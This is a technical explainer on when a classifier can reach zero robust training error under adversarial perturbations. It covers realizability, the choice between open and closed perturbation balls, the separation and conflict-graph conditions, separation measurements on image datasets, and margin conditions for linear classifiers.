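# When a classifier can have zero robust training error, and what that requires

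## Robust training error and what "realizable" means

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or + or − to a point in the plane. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier that labels the original correctly mislabels the altered version. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013, that Biggio and colleagues independently observed the same thing, and that work on spam filters had run into it about a decade before. The paper also describes two kinds of attack: poisoning attacks, in which the adversary tampers with the training data, and evasion attacks, in which the training data are clean and the adversary alters inputs only once the classifier is in use.

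Robust training error belongs to the study of evasion, in which the training set is clean and the adversary alters inputs later. It is the share of training examples that the classifier would label incorrectly under at least one alteration open to the adversary. Zero robust training error therefore requires a correct label for every example under every such alteration. This is a much stronger requirement than labelling the unaltered examples correctly, and it is impossible to meet with some data and some kinds of classifier.

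### The adversary and the robust loss

The training set S consists of m examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), where each xᵢ is an input and each yᵢ is a label, +1 or −1. The perturbation set U(x) is the set of all inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) allows U(x) to be any non-empty set, but the usual choice is a ball, the set of all points within distance δ of x, where δ is called the perturbation budget. The most common norm for measuring distance in this field is the max norm, ‖x‖∞, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate of x. Under this norm, the adversary may move every coordinate by up to δ at the same time. A max-norm ball in the plane is a square of side 2δ. For an image, the ball contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at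 most δ. For strings of bits, distance usually means Hamming distance, the number of flipped bits.

The 0/1 robust loss of a classifier h on an example (x, y) is 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the training set gives the robust training error, also known as the robust empirical error:

err(h; S) = (1/m) · Σᵢ max { 1[h(z) ≠ yᵢ] : z ∈ U(xᵢ) }

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The formula takes the worst case within each ball and then averages across the balls. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) use the same quantity in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, seven years after Montasser and colleagues.

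The robust training error is an average of zeros and ones, so it is zero exactly when every term is zero, meaning h(z) = yᵢ for every i and every z in U(xᵢ). In other words, h must be constant on the ball around each training point, with the correct label. A classifier that outputs + everywhere is constant on every ball but wrong on the negative examples. Each training point lies in its own ball, so zero robust training error implies zero ordinary training error. The two errors are equal at δ = 0. Raising δ enlarges the balls, so the robust training error of a fixed classifier never falls.

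A single misclassified z proves that an example counts as a mistake, but checking finitely many correctly classified points cannot prove that it doesn't, because a ball in ordinary space has infinitely many points. Gourdeau and colleagues note that for functions on real vectors, it is in general unclear how to evaluate the robust loss unless the classifier has structure to exploit. The error rate found by an attack is therefore only a lower bound on the robust training error, even when the attack finds no adversarial examples. The same limit applies to adversarial training, which fits a model to perturbed versions of its training examples. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats such methods as heuristics for minimizing the robust training error, so a model trained this way may appear to have zero robust training error until a better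 attack finds a mistake.

### Function classes and realizability

Learners rarely search over all functions. They fix a class, and two classes carry most of the theory that follows.

A halfspace is a linear classifier, sgn(w·x + b), where sgn(t) is +1 for t ≥ 0 and −1 for t < 0. In the plane, its boundary is a line, with points labeled +1 on one side and −1 on the other. A polynomial threshold function, or PTF, outputs the sign of a polynomial in the input coordinates, so a halfspace is a PTF of degree 1. A degree-2 PTF has the form sgn(xᵀAx + b·x + c), where A is a matrix of quadratic coefficients. In the plane, its boundary can be an ellipse, a hyperbola or a pair of lines. Setting A to zero gives a halfspace.

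The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class is by the size of the largest set of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on one line, but cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points. For degree-d PTFs on n variables, the VC dimension is at most of order nᵈ. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses this bound. The VC dimension governs how many examples ordinary learning needs, but it counts only labellings of the points themselves and does not account for the balls around them.

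Robust empirical risk minimization, or robust ERM, chooses from a class a function with the smallest robust training error. It is a proper method because its output belongs to the class. An improper learner may return any function, such as a majority vote over several halfspaces, which is usually not a halfspace. The distinction matters for hardness results because a proof that no fast algorithm can output a robust PTF does not rule out a fast algorithm that outputs some other equally robust function.

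Training data are robustly realizable by a class, at budget δ, if some function in the class has zero robust training error on them. For a distribution over examples, the corresponding condition concerns the expected robust loss, and definitions differ slightly. Montasser and colleagues require some function in the class to have an expected robust loss of exactly zero. Hanneke and Shaeiri require only that the infimum over the class be zero, so functions in the class can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The two conditions are equivalent on a finite training set of m examples, because robust training error is always a multiple of 1/m, so any function with error below 1/m has zero error.

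Realizability depends on the data, the function class and the perturbation budget, and a change in any of them can destroy it. Much of the theory assumes it. A guarantee "in the realizable case" does not apply to data that no function in the class fits robustly. Learning without this assumption is called agnostic learning, and its goal is a robust error close to the lowest achievable within the class.

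### Three points in the plane

These notions differ, for example, on three training points under the max norm: (−2, 0) and (2, 0) with label +, and (0, 1) with label −.

We first allow any function as the classifier. The distance from (0, 1) to either positive point is max(2, 1) = 2, so for any δ below 1 the square around the negative point does not overlap either positive square. The function that outputs − on that square and + everywhere else then has zero robust training error. At δ = 1 the squares touch, and no function works because the point (1, ½) is at distance 1 from both (2, 0) and (0, 1) and would need both labels.

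Halfspaces do worse. Suppose a halfspace is robust at budget δ. For any t up to δ the adversary can lift the two positive points to (−2, t) and (2, t), and both must still receive +. The region where a halfspace outputs + is convex, so the midpoint (0, t) receives + as well. But the adversary can also lower the negative point to (0, 1 − t), which must receive −. At t = ½ these are the same point. A robust halfspace thus requires δ < ½, and sgn(½ − x₂), whose boundary is the horizontal line halfway up, is robust at every such budget. (The margin condition for halfspaces generalizes this calculation.)

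Degree-2 PTFs avoid the robust errors that halfspaces make here. The classifier sgn(x₁² − 1) outputs − on the vertical strip between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, and + outside it. When δ < 1, the adversary cannot move a positive point to |x₁| ≤ 1 or the negative point to |x₁| ≥ 1. All three squares therefore get the right label at every budget below 1, and no function could do better on these data.

When δ = ¾, the halfspace sgn(½ − x₂) labels all three training points correctly but has a robust training error of 1, because the adversary can move each point across the line. The classifier that always outputs + is wrong on (0, 1) but robustly correct on the other two points, so its robust training error is ⅓. No halfspace can reach zero at this δ, so ⅓ is the minimum for the class. Robust ERM over halfspaces would therefore not return sgn(½ − x₂). It could return the constant classifier or sgn(0.8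 − x₂), which labels all three points correctly but is robust only around the positive ones. Both have a robust training error of ⅓, although only the constant classifier mislabels a training point. Halfspaces can label three points that are not on a line in every possible way, so the VC dimension does not reveal this failure.

The same numbers separate four questions that the phrase "zero robust training error is possible" can run together.

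At δ = ¾, some function achieves zero robust training error because the squares with opposite labels do not intersect.

At δ = ¾, some degree-2 PTF achieves zero robust training error, but no halfspace does. At δ = 0.4, both classes contain a function that achieves it.

With three points in the plane, one can find such a function by eye. The harder question is how the running time of finding one grows with the number of examples and the number of coordinates n. Awasthi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces that achieves robustness at the full budget. For degree-2 PTFs, they prove that the same task is computationally hard under standard assumptions, even when a perfect robust fit exists. To measure how much robustness a fast algorithm has to give up, they define γ-approximate robust learning. Given data that some function in the class fits robustly at budget δ, the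 algorithm must produce a function from the class that is robust at the smaller budget δ/γ, up to a small error on the distribution. In the three-point example with δ = 0.9 and γ = 2, the smaller budget is 0.45, and sgn(½ − x₂) would do, since it is a degree-2 PTF whose quadratic coefficients are zero.

Zero robust training error does not guarantee correct predictions on new data. At δ = ¾, the strip classifier sgn(x₁² − 1) and the function that outputs − only on the square around (0, 1) both have zero robust training error. At the new point (0, −3), the strip classifier outputs − and the other function outputs +, and the training set does not determine which is correct. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of VC dimension 1, robust ERM can fail on new examples even when the data are realizable.

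A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A robust function may exist but lie outside the class. If the class does contain one, there may be no fast algorithm that can find it. And if an algorithm finds a function that fits the training data, that function may still do badly on new data.

### Two meanings of a robust mistake

The robust loss defined above compares the classifier's output at the perturbed point, h(z), with y, the label of the original example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(z) with: the classifier's own output at the original point, the true label of the original point, or the true label of the perturbed point.

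The condition h(z) ≠ h(x) detects only changes in the classifier's output. A constant classifier therefore has no adversarial examples under this definition, however inaccurate it is. This problem disappears on the training data if h labels every training point correctly. Then h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, so h(z) ≠ h(xᵢ) exactly when h(z) ≠ yᵢ. Awasthi and colleagues rely on this equivalence. They define an adversarial example by a change of output, and their learning algorithm separately requires h to label the training points correctly.

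The other two definitions differ when the correct label changes inside the ball around x. Let c be the true function, which assigns each input its correct label. Gourdeau and colleagues call the loss "constant in the ball" if a mistake means that some z in the ball has h(z) ≠ c(x), and "exact in the ball" if it means that some z in the ball has h(z) ≠ c(z). The first definition requires the classifier to keep the label c(x) throughout the ball, while the second requires it to give each point its own correct label.

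The two definitions can favor different classifiers, as the three points show. Suppose the true function is the halfspace sgn(½ − x₂), which agrees with all three labels, and let δ = ¾ again. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the true function has robust training error 1 and the strip classifier has 0. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the true function has error 0 by definition, but the strip classifier makes a mistake near (2, 0). At (2, 0.7) it outputs +, while the true function outputs −.

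Gourdeau and colleagues show that this can happen outside contrived data sets. They work with strings of n bits and an adversary who may flip a few of them. A dictator function outputs the value of one coordinate. Flipping that coordinate changes the label, so an adversary with a budget of one bit can defeat a dictator at every input. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones among some chosen coordinates is odd or even, so flipping any one of those coordinates changes the label. The constant-in-the-ball robust risk of a parity function (its expected robust loss), measured against itself as the truth, is therefore 1 under every distribution. Under the uniform distribution, a constant function has a risk of only ½ on the same problem, which makes it "more robust" than the truth. For a conjunction of k coordinates, which outputs 1 only if all k bits are 1, they calculate a self-risk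 of (k + 1)/2ᵏ under the uniform distribution when the adversary can flip one bit. At k = 10 that is only about 1 percent, but it is eleven times the risk of always outputting 0.

This happens because the balls overlap. If the balls around the possible inputs join into one connected region, a function that is constant on each ball is constant on the whole region, so zero risk is possible only if the true function is constant. The constant-in-the-ball definition therefore describes success poorly on problems where one bit or one small step changes the correct answer. For this reason, both Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition.

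The exact-in-the-ball definition, however, is hard to use on a training set because it requires the true labels of points outside that set. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with two dictators, one that returns the first bit and one that returns the second, on a distribution where those two bits always agree. Both dictators give every training example the same label, but they disagree if one of the two bits is flipped. If one dictator is the truth and the other is the learner's output, the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1, and no amount of training data would reveal it. The constant-in-the-ball loss needs only the classifier and the example's given label. It also makes sense when there is no true function, such as when identical inputs sometimes carry different labels.

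From here on, a classifier makes a robust mistake on a training example (x, y) if it gives any point in the perturbation set a label other than y. This is the constant-in-the-ball definition with y in place of c(x). Avoiding such mistakes is a sensible aim when perturbations within the budget do not change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition truth proximity, and it is plausible for changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice. Where truth proximity fails, zero robust training error may still be attainable, but it is no longer evidence that the classifier's labels match the true ones.

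### Whether the ball includes its surface

Whether the balls are open or closed matters when two training points with opposite labels are exactly 2δ apart. A closed ball includes the points at distance exactly δ from its centre, and an open ball excludes them. The midpoint between the two training points is at distance δ from each, so it belongs to both closed balls and would need two labels. No function then has zero robust training error. The open balls don't overlap, so a function that gives each ball its own label succeeds. This happens at δ = 1 in the three-point example, where sgn(x₁² − 1) is still robust if the squares are open, but no function is robust if they are closed.

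The literature uses both open and closed balls. Awasthi and colleagues use closed balls, as does *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021). Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, use open ones, partly because expected robust loss requires assigning a probability to the set of inputs whose ball contains a wrongly labelled point. With open balls, this set is a union of open balls, so it is open and has a well-defined probability. With closed balls, it can fall outside the standard family of measurable sets. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) warns that the two models are intuitively similar but can differ considerably in their mathematics. Pydi and Jog (2022) examine these measurability problems in detail in *The Many Faces of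 Adversarial Risk* and state that zero risk requires the two classes to be at least 2δ apart. If they are exactly 2δ apart, whether zero risk is possible depends on whether the ball includes its surface.

For a finite training set, the measurability problem does not arise because one only counts examples, so the choice between open and closed balls matters only when balls touch. Balls are closed from here on, except in discussions of sources that use open ones. With closed balls, a robust fit by a PTF can always be adjusted so that the polynomial stays a fixed distance away from zero on every ball. Because sgn(0) is +1, a polynomial p must be strictly negative on the negative balls but may touch zero on the positive ones. A continuous function on a closed ball attains its maximum, so over the finitely many negative balls p stays below some −s with s > 0. Adding s/2 to p gives a polynomial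 of the same degree that is at least s/2 on every positive ball and below −s/2 on every negative one. With open balls, such an adjustment is sometimes impossible. At δ = 1, x₁² − 1 has the right sign throughout all three open squares, but no polynomial can keep a fixed distance from zero on them, because squares with opposite labels share boundary points such as (1, ½) and polynomials are continuous.

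## When any classifier at all can be robust on the training set

If a learner may use any function as its classifier, however irregular, zero robust training error is impossible only when two training examples with different labels have overlapping perturbation sets. An input in the overlap would need both labels, as in the three-point example, so any classifier makes a robust mistake on at least one of the two examples.

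If there is no such overlap, a classifier can output + on the perturbation set of every positive example and − everywhere else. It is correct on the positive sets by construction, and on the negative sets because none of them shares a point with a positive set. Zero robust training error is therefore possible exactly when no two examples with different labels have intersecting perturbation sets. This holds for any adversary because the argument does not depend on the shape of the sets. Gourdeau and colleagues state the condition for bit strings as a requirement that the two classes do not intersect after each is expanded by the budget.

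For balls, the condition comes down to a distance. If the closed balls of radius δ around x and x′ share a point z, the triangle inequality gives

dist(x, x′) ≤ dist(x, z) + dist(z, x′) ≤ 2δ.

Conversely, if x and x′ are at most 2δ apart in some norm, their midpoint is within δ of both. The balls are therefore disjoint exactly when the distance exceeds 2δ. Bit strings have no midpoints in general, but flipping half of the bits in which two strings differ serves the same purpose. The separation of a training set is the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. Some function is robust on all the examples exactly when δ is below the critical budget, which is half the separation. For the three points in the plane, the critical budget is 1.

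### Nearest neighbour as a robust fit

The function above depends on δ. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, does equally well without knowing the budget. Let x be a training point with label y, let z be a point within δ of x, and let x′ be any training point with a different label. If the separation exceeds 2δ, then

dist(z, x′) ≥ dist(x, x′) − dist(x, z) > 2δ − δ = δ ≥ dist(z, x).

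Every training point with a different label is farther from z than x is, so the closest training point to z has label y. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore has zero robust training error at every budget at which any function does. A robust fit is also easy to find. We can check whether one exists by computing the distance between every two training points, and if it does, the nearest-neighbour rule only has to store the training set.

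Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove a similar result for whole distributions. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be the sets of all inputs with each label, and suppose that they are at least 2r apart. The classifier outputs the sign of

f(x) = (dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺)) / 2r.

The function f is at least 1 on X⁺ and at most −1 on X⁻. Moving the input a distance t changes f by at most t/r, so a move of length r can bring f to zero but not past it. Closed balls again need a separation strictly above 2r. If X⁺ and X⁻ are the positive and negative training points, the sign of f is the nearest-neighbour rule. Yang and colleagues also give a multiclass version, which picks the class whose set is closest.

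### The least possible error when balls overlap

A training set may fail the condition because of one pair of points or thousands of pairs, and we can measure how badly it fails with a graph. Each training example is a vertex, and an edge joins any two examples with different labels whose balls meet. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) calls this the conflict graph.

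Any classifier makes a robust mistake on at least one end of every edge, so its mistakes form a vertex cover, a set of vertices that touches every edge. Conversely, the examples outside any vertex cover have no conflicts with one another, so some classifier is robust on all of them and makes mistakes only within the cover. The least possible robust training error is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover divided by the number of examples.

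Consider four points on a line with δ = 1, labeled + at 0, − at 1.5, + at 3 and − at 6. The point at 1.5 conflicts with those at 0 and 3, because each is 1.5 away. The points at 3 and 6 are 3 apart and do not conflict. The point at 1.5 covers both of the graph's edges, so the lowest possible robust training error is ¼. A classifier that outputs + below 4.5 and − from 4.5 up achieves this, with an error only at 1.5.

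The nearest-neighbour rule does much worse on these data. It changes label at 0.75, 2.25 and 4.5, and the adversary can push 0, 1.5 and 3 across one of these boundaries, so its robust training error is ¾. Deleting the point at 1.5 and applying the rule to the other three lowers this error, because the only boundary is then at 4.5. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work on this kind of method, called adversarial pruning, which removes training examples until the classes are far enough apart.

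Finding a smallest vertex cover is NP-hard in general, but with two classes the graph is bipartite, because every edge joins a positive example to a negative one. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices. Any cover needs a separate vertex for each edge of a matching, so no cover can be smaller than the largest matching. In a bipartite graph, the König–Egerváry theorem shows that the smallest cover is the same size as the largest matching, which fast algorithms can find.

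The proof of the theorem also constructs the cover. It marks every positive example that the largest matching leaves out, then every example that can be reached from these by moving to negative examples along edges outside the matching and back to positive ones along edges in it. The cover consists of the marked negative examples and the unmarked positive ones. In the example on the line, the edge between 0 and 1.5 is a largest matching, and it leaves out the positive point at 3. Starting from 3, the procedure reaches 1.5 and then 0. The cover is the point at 1.5, because it is the only marked negative point and every positive point is marked.

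Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive the same quantity by pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other. A pair scores 0 if the adversary can turn both inputs into the same one, and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest achievable average score and the classes are equally common, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve is (1 − C)/2. For the points on the line, the best pairing matches 0 with 1.5, which scores 0, and 3 with 6, which scores 1, so C = ½ and the lowest robust error is again ¼. Their theorem also covers continuous distributions.

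They applied it to three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in every collection. Under the max norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the least error was zero at every budget they tried except δ = 0.5, where it jumped to ½. At that budget the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, with every pixel at ½, so no classifier can have zero robust error on a data set with two labels.

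Under the Euclidean norm, conflicts appear more gradually. Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) used 5,000 training images per class, again 3 against 7, and computed the least possible cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the lowest probability that the classifier gives the correct label anywhere in the ball around an image. It can be zero only if the classifier is fully confident in the correct label throughout every ball, which again requires a graph without edges. The least loss rose noticeably above zero only past a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The first overlap may come a little earlier, since one conflict among 10,000 images barely changes the average.

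Training does not reach these limits. In the 2019 experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues, adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 classes stopped converging at Euclidean budgets above 1.5, although a perfect robust fit exists at more than twice that budget. On Fashion-MNIST at budget 5.0, where conflicts are unavoidable, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.401, according to the 2021 paper. Adversarial training reached 0.451, and assigning probability ½ to each class would give 0.693. The gap between adversarial training and the optimum was much larger in robust error than in cross-entropy. So high robust training error on these data is usually not evidence that the balls overlap, and may come from the optimization or the limits of the network.

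### More than two classes

The condition for zero error is the same with any number of classes, since it concerns only pairs of examples. When the condition fails, the least error has to be calculated differently with more than two classes. With three classes, the conflict graph can contain triangles, so it need not be bipartite, and the equality between covers and matchings may no longer hold. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, note that finding the best classifier then amounts to finding the largest set of examples with no conflicts among them, which is NP-hard on general graphs.

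They avoid this by letting the classifier randomize its answers. Let q be the probability that it labels a given example correctly under the worst perturbation. If several examples, each from a different class, have perturbation sets that all share a point, their values of q sum to at most 1, because the probabilities of their labels at that point do. Maximizing the average of q under these constraints is a linear program, and its solution gives the lowest expected error.

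Randomizing the labels can help with three classes, although it never does with two. Place one point from each class at the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane with side 1.9, and let δ = 1 in Euclidean distance. Any two of the discs of radius 1 around these points overlap, but the centre of the triangle is 1.10 from each corner, so the three discs have no common point. A classifier with fixed labels can be robust on only one point, so its error is at least ⅔. A randomized classifier can choose with equal probability between the two candidate labels wherever two discs overlap, which lowers the expected error to ½ as long as the adversary cannot foresee the choice. If the side is 1.7, all three discs contain the centre, and randomizing no longer helps. Under the max norm the discs become squares, and three squares that overlap in pairs always share a common point, so randomizing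 cannot help with only three points.

Conflicting groups of three or more examples made little difference on real images. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 3, Dai and colleagues counted about 3 million conflicting groups of three examples and 10 million of four, but adding them to the program left the computed bound unchanged. Any such group contains conflicting pairs, so no classifier can have zero robust error on the full ten-class training set at this budget, although classes 3 and 7 alone still show no measurable loss.

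At budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, the lower bound for CIFAR-10 was zero. A zero bound from pairs alone means that no pair conflicts, so some classifier has zero robust training error. The best published error rates for models with proven robustness were 0.6 and 0.8 at these budgets. In a smaller test with 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships, a standard robust training method could not reduce training error much below 0.6 at a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero.

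### How far apart image classes are

Yang and colleagues measured separation under the max norm, using an exact search for the closest differently labelled image. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). The table gives their results next to the budgets that experiments on each data set usually allow the adversary. The fourth column is the critical budget, which is half the value in the third. The last two columns give the separation after they randomly reassigned the labels, and the smallest distance from any test image to a training image with a different label.

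| Data set | Usual budget | Separation of training set | Half the separation | Separation with random labels | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.231 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.224 |

All four data sets meet the condition at the usual budgets. SVHN comes closest to failing it, with a critical budget only 1.5 times the usual one, compared with 18 times for Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers lose accuracy on such data because of current training methods, not because robustness inherently requires it.

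The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few bad examples. One SVHN training image appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another is clearly mislabelled and lies very close to a correctly labelled image. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two more are very noisy.

No classifier can have zero robust training error on the full SVHN or Restricted ImageNet training set at any budget, or even zero ordinary error, because each set contains identical images with different labels. The effect on average error is small, though. In SVHN's conflict graph, removing three of the 73,257 training images removes every conflict at the usual budget, so the lowest possible robust training error is at most 3/73,257, or about 0.004 percent. For Restricted ImageNet, at most eight of 257,748 images need to be removed.

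Later work has found similar flaws. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicate images with different labels among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It also reports that images of different classes are typically some distance apart, but it measures the distance between features extracted by trained networks, not between pixels. That does not establish robustness to pixel changes, which requires a pixel distance greater than 2δ.

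The condition is so weak that MNIST and CIFAR-10 meet it even with random labels, with a separation still above twice the usual perturbation budget. Some function then has zero robust training error even though the images contain no information about the labels. The condition also does not establish truth proximity, because it compares the training images only with each other.

### From the sample to the distribution

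Examples in a training set can be well separated even when the distribution they come from is not. Adding examples can create new close pairs but cannot remove old ones, so the measured separation can shrink but not increase as the set grows. On the three image sets that Bhagoji and colleagues studied in their 2021 paper, the least possible loss rose with the number of images. They also drew samples from two overlapping bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in 100 dimensions, for which they could calculate the true least loss. At small budgets the samples showed no conflicts, although the true least loss was already above zero, and the discrepancy grew with the dimension.

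As an extreme case, suppose we draw 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative points from the same standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. The labels don't depend on the points' positions, so every classifier is wrong on half of all new points. But two random points are typically about 14 apart in Euclidean distance, and even the closest of the million pairs with different labels is usually more than 9 apart. The nearest-neighbour rule then has zero robust training error at a budget of 4.5.

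Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. They rely instead on the finding that no test image comes within twice the usual perturbation budget of a differently labelled training image. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are fresh draws from the same source, then, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would come that close, though some still might.

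It also doesn't mean that the nearest-neighbour rule would label new images correctly. As *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, an image can be far from every other class and even farther from its own. On CIFAR-10, the average max-norm distance from a training image to the closest one with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones, so the real classes are hardly farther apart on average than random groups of the same images.

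## Linear classifiers: the margin as the exact condition

The nearest-neighbour rule is robust whenever any function is, because its boundary can bend around each training point. A halfspace has one flat boundary for the whole training set, so it usually needs more separation between the classes. The flat boundary also makes robustness easy to check, because one inequality per training example is enough to check the whole ball around it.

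### The dual norm

A halfspace sgn(w·x + b) takes its label from the sign of the score w·x + b. If the adversary replaces x with x + u, where ‖u‖ ≤ δ, the score changes by w·u. The largest change the adversary can force in either direction is δ‖w‖⋆, where

‖w‖⋆ = max { w·u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }

is the dual norm of w. The worst perturbation of an example (x, y) therefore lowers y(w·x + b) by exactly δ‖w‖⋆, and the halfspace has zero robust training error exactly when

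yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > δ‖w‖⋆ for every training example i.

Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, prove this condition for halfspaces with b = 0. The same argument works for non-zero b, because the adversary cannot change b. For positive examples, equality is also enough, but slightly increasing the constant term makes every inequality strict, as with PTFs earlier.

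Under the max norm, the adversary does best by moving every coordinate by the full δ, each in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong label. The score then changes by δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the dual of the max norm is the sum of absolute values. Under the Euclidean norm, the best move is straight towards the boundary, parallel to w. It changes the score by δ times the Euclidean length of w, so the Euclidean norm is its own dual. More generally, the dual of the p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinates) is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

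If we divide the condition by ‖w‖⋆, its left side becomes the distance from xᵢ to the boundary in the adversary's norm, which is the margin. So the halfspace has zero robust training error exactly when it classifies every training point correctly with a margin above δ.

The choice of norm affects which halfspace has the widest margin. Take a negative example at (0, 0) and a positive one at (3, 4). The boundary with the widest Euclidean margin is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them, with w = (3, 4)/5 and a margin of 2.5. The absolute weights of this halfspace sum to 1.4, so its margin under the max norm is 2.5/1.4, or about 1.79. The halfspace sgn(x₂ − 2), which ignores the first coordinate, has a larger max-norm margin of 2.

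With many coordinates the difference can be much larger. If all n coordinates of w are equal in absolute value, their absolute values sum to √n times the Euclidean length of w. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, √n is 28, so a max-norm budget of 0.1 can shift the score as far as a Euclidean budget of 2.8. If all the weight is on one pixel, equal budgets in the two norms can shift the score equally far. Among halfspaces with the same Euclidean margin, those that rely on few coordinates therefore tend to be more robust to max-norm perturbations.

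### Finding a robust halfspace

The margin condition also gives a fast way to search for w and b. Multiplying both by the same positive number changes neither the classifier nor the truth of the condition, so we can scale any robust halfspace until it satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ δ‖w‖⋆ + 1 on every example. For the max norm, we add an unknown tⱼ for each coordinate as an upper bound on |wⱼ| and require

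yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ δ(t₁ + … + tₙ) + 1 for each example i,

−tⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ tⱼ for each coordinate j.

These constraints form a linear program with 2n + 1 unknowns and m + 2n constraints, which is solvable in polynomial time. Every solution gives a robust halfspace, because the tⱼ add up to at least ‖w‖⋆. If the program has no solution, no halfspace is robust at this budget, since a robust one would satisfy the constraints with tⱼ = |wⱼ|.

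For the Euclidean norm, the length of w must be at most (yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1)/δ for every example i. This is a second-order cone constraint, because it bounds the length of a vector by a linear function, and standard solvers also handle programs with such constraints efficiently.

We can also find the largest budget directly by maximizing the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) subject to ‖w‖⋆ ≤ 1. For the Euclidean norm, this is the hard-margin support vector machine, the classical method that picks the separating boundary with the widest margin.

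If both labels occur, some halfspace is robust exactly when δ is less than half the distance between the convex hull of the positive examples and that of the negative examples, measured in the adversary's norm. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For the three corners of a triangle, it is the filled triangle.

No halfspace can have zero robust training error if the convex hulls of the positive and negative examples are at most 2δ apart. Let p and q be the closest points of the positive and negative hulls. The adversary can shift every positive example by (q − p)/2 and every negative one by (p − q)/2, since both shifts have length at most δ. Both shifted hulls then contain the midpoint of p and q. The regions on either side of a halfspace's boundary are convex, so a halfspace that labelled all the shifted examples correctly would have to label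 this midpoint both + and −, which is impossible.

Now suppose that the hulls are a distance D > 2δ apart. The differences p′ − q′ between points p′ of the positive hull and q′ of the negative hull form a convex set that does not meet the open ball of radius D around the origin. A hyperplane therefore separates this set from the ball, which gives a w with ‖w‖⋆ = 1 and w·(p′ − q′) ≥ D for every such pair. If we choose b so that the boundary lies halfway between the hulls, every training point has a margin of at least D/2, which exceeds δ.

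In the three-point example, the positive hull is the segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), and the negative hull is the point (0, 1). The max-norm distance from (0, 1) to a point (s, 0) on the segment is max(|s|, 1), so the hulls are 1 apart. Halfspaces can therefore be robust up to a budget of ½, as calculated earlier. The halfspace sgn(½ − x₂) has w = (0, −1) and b = ½, so ‖w‖⋆ = 1 and all three margins equal ½. Under the Euclidean norm, the distance between the hulls is still 1, although the critical budget for arbitrary functions rises from 1 to √5/2 (about 1.12). Halfspaces are limited by the point (0, 0), which is in the positive hull but is not a training example.

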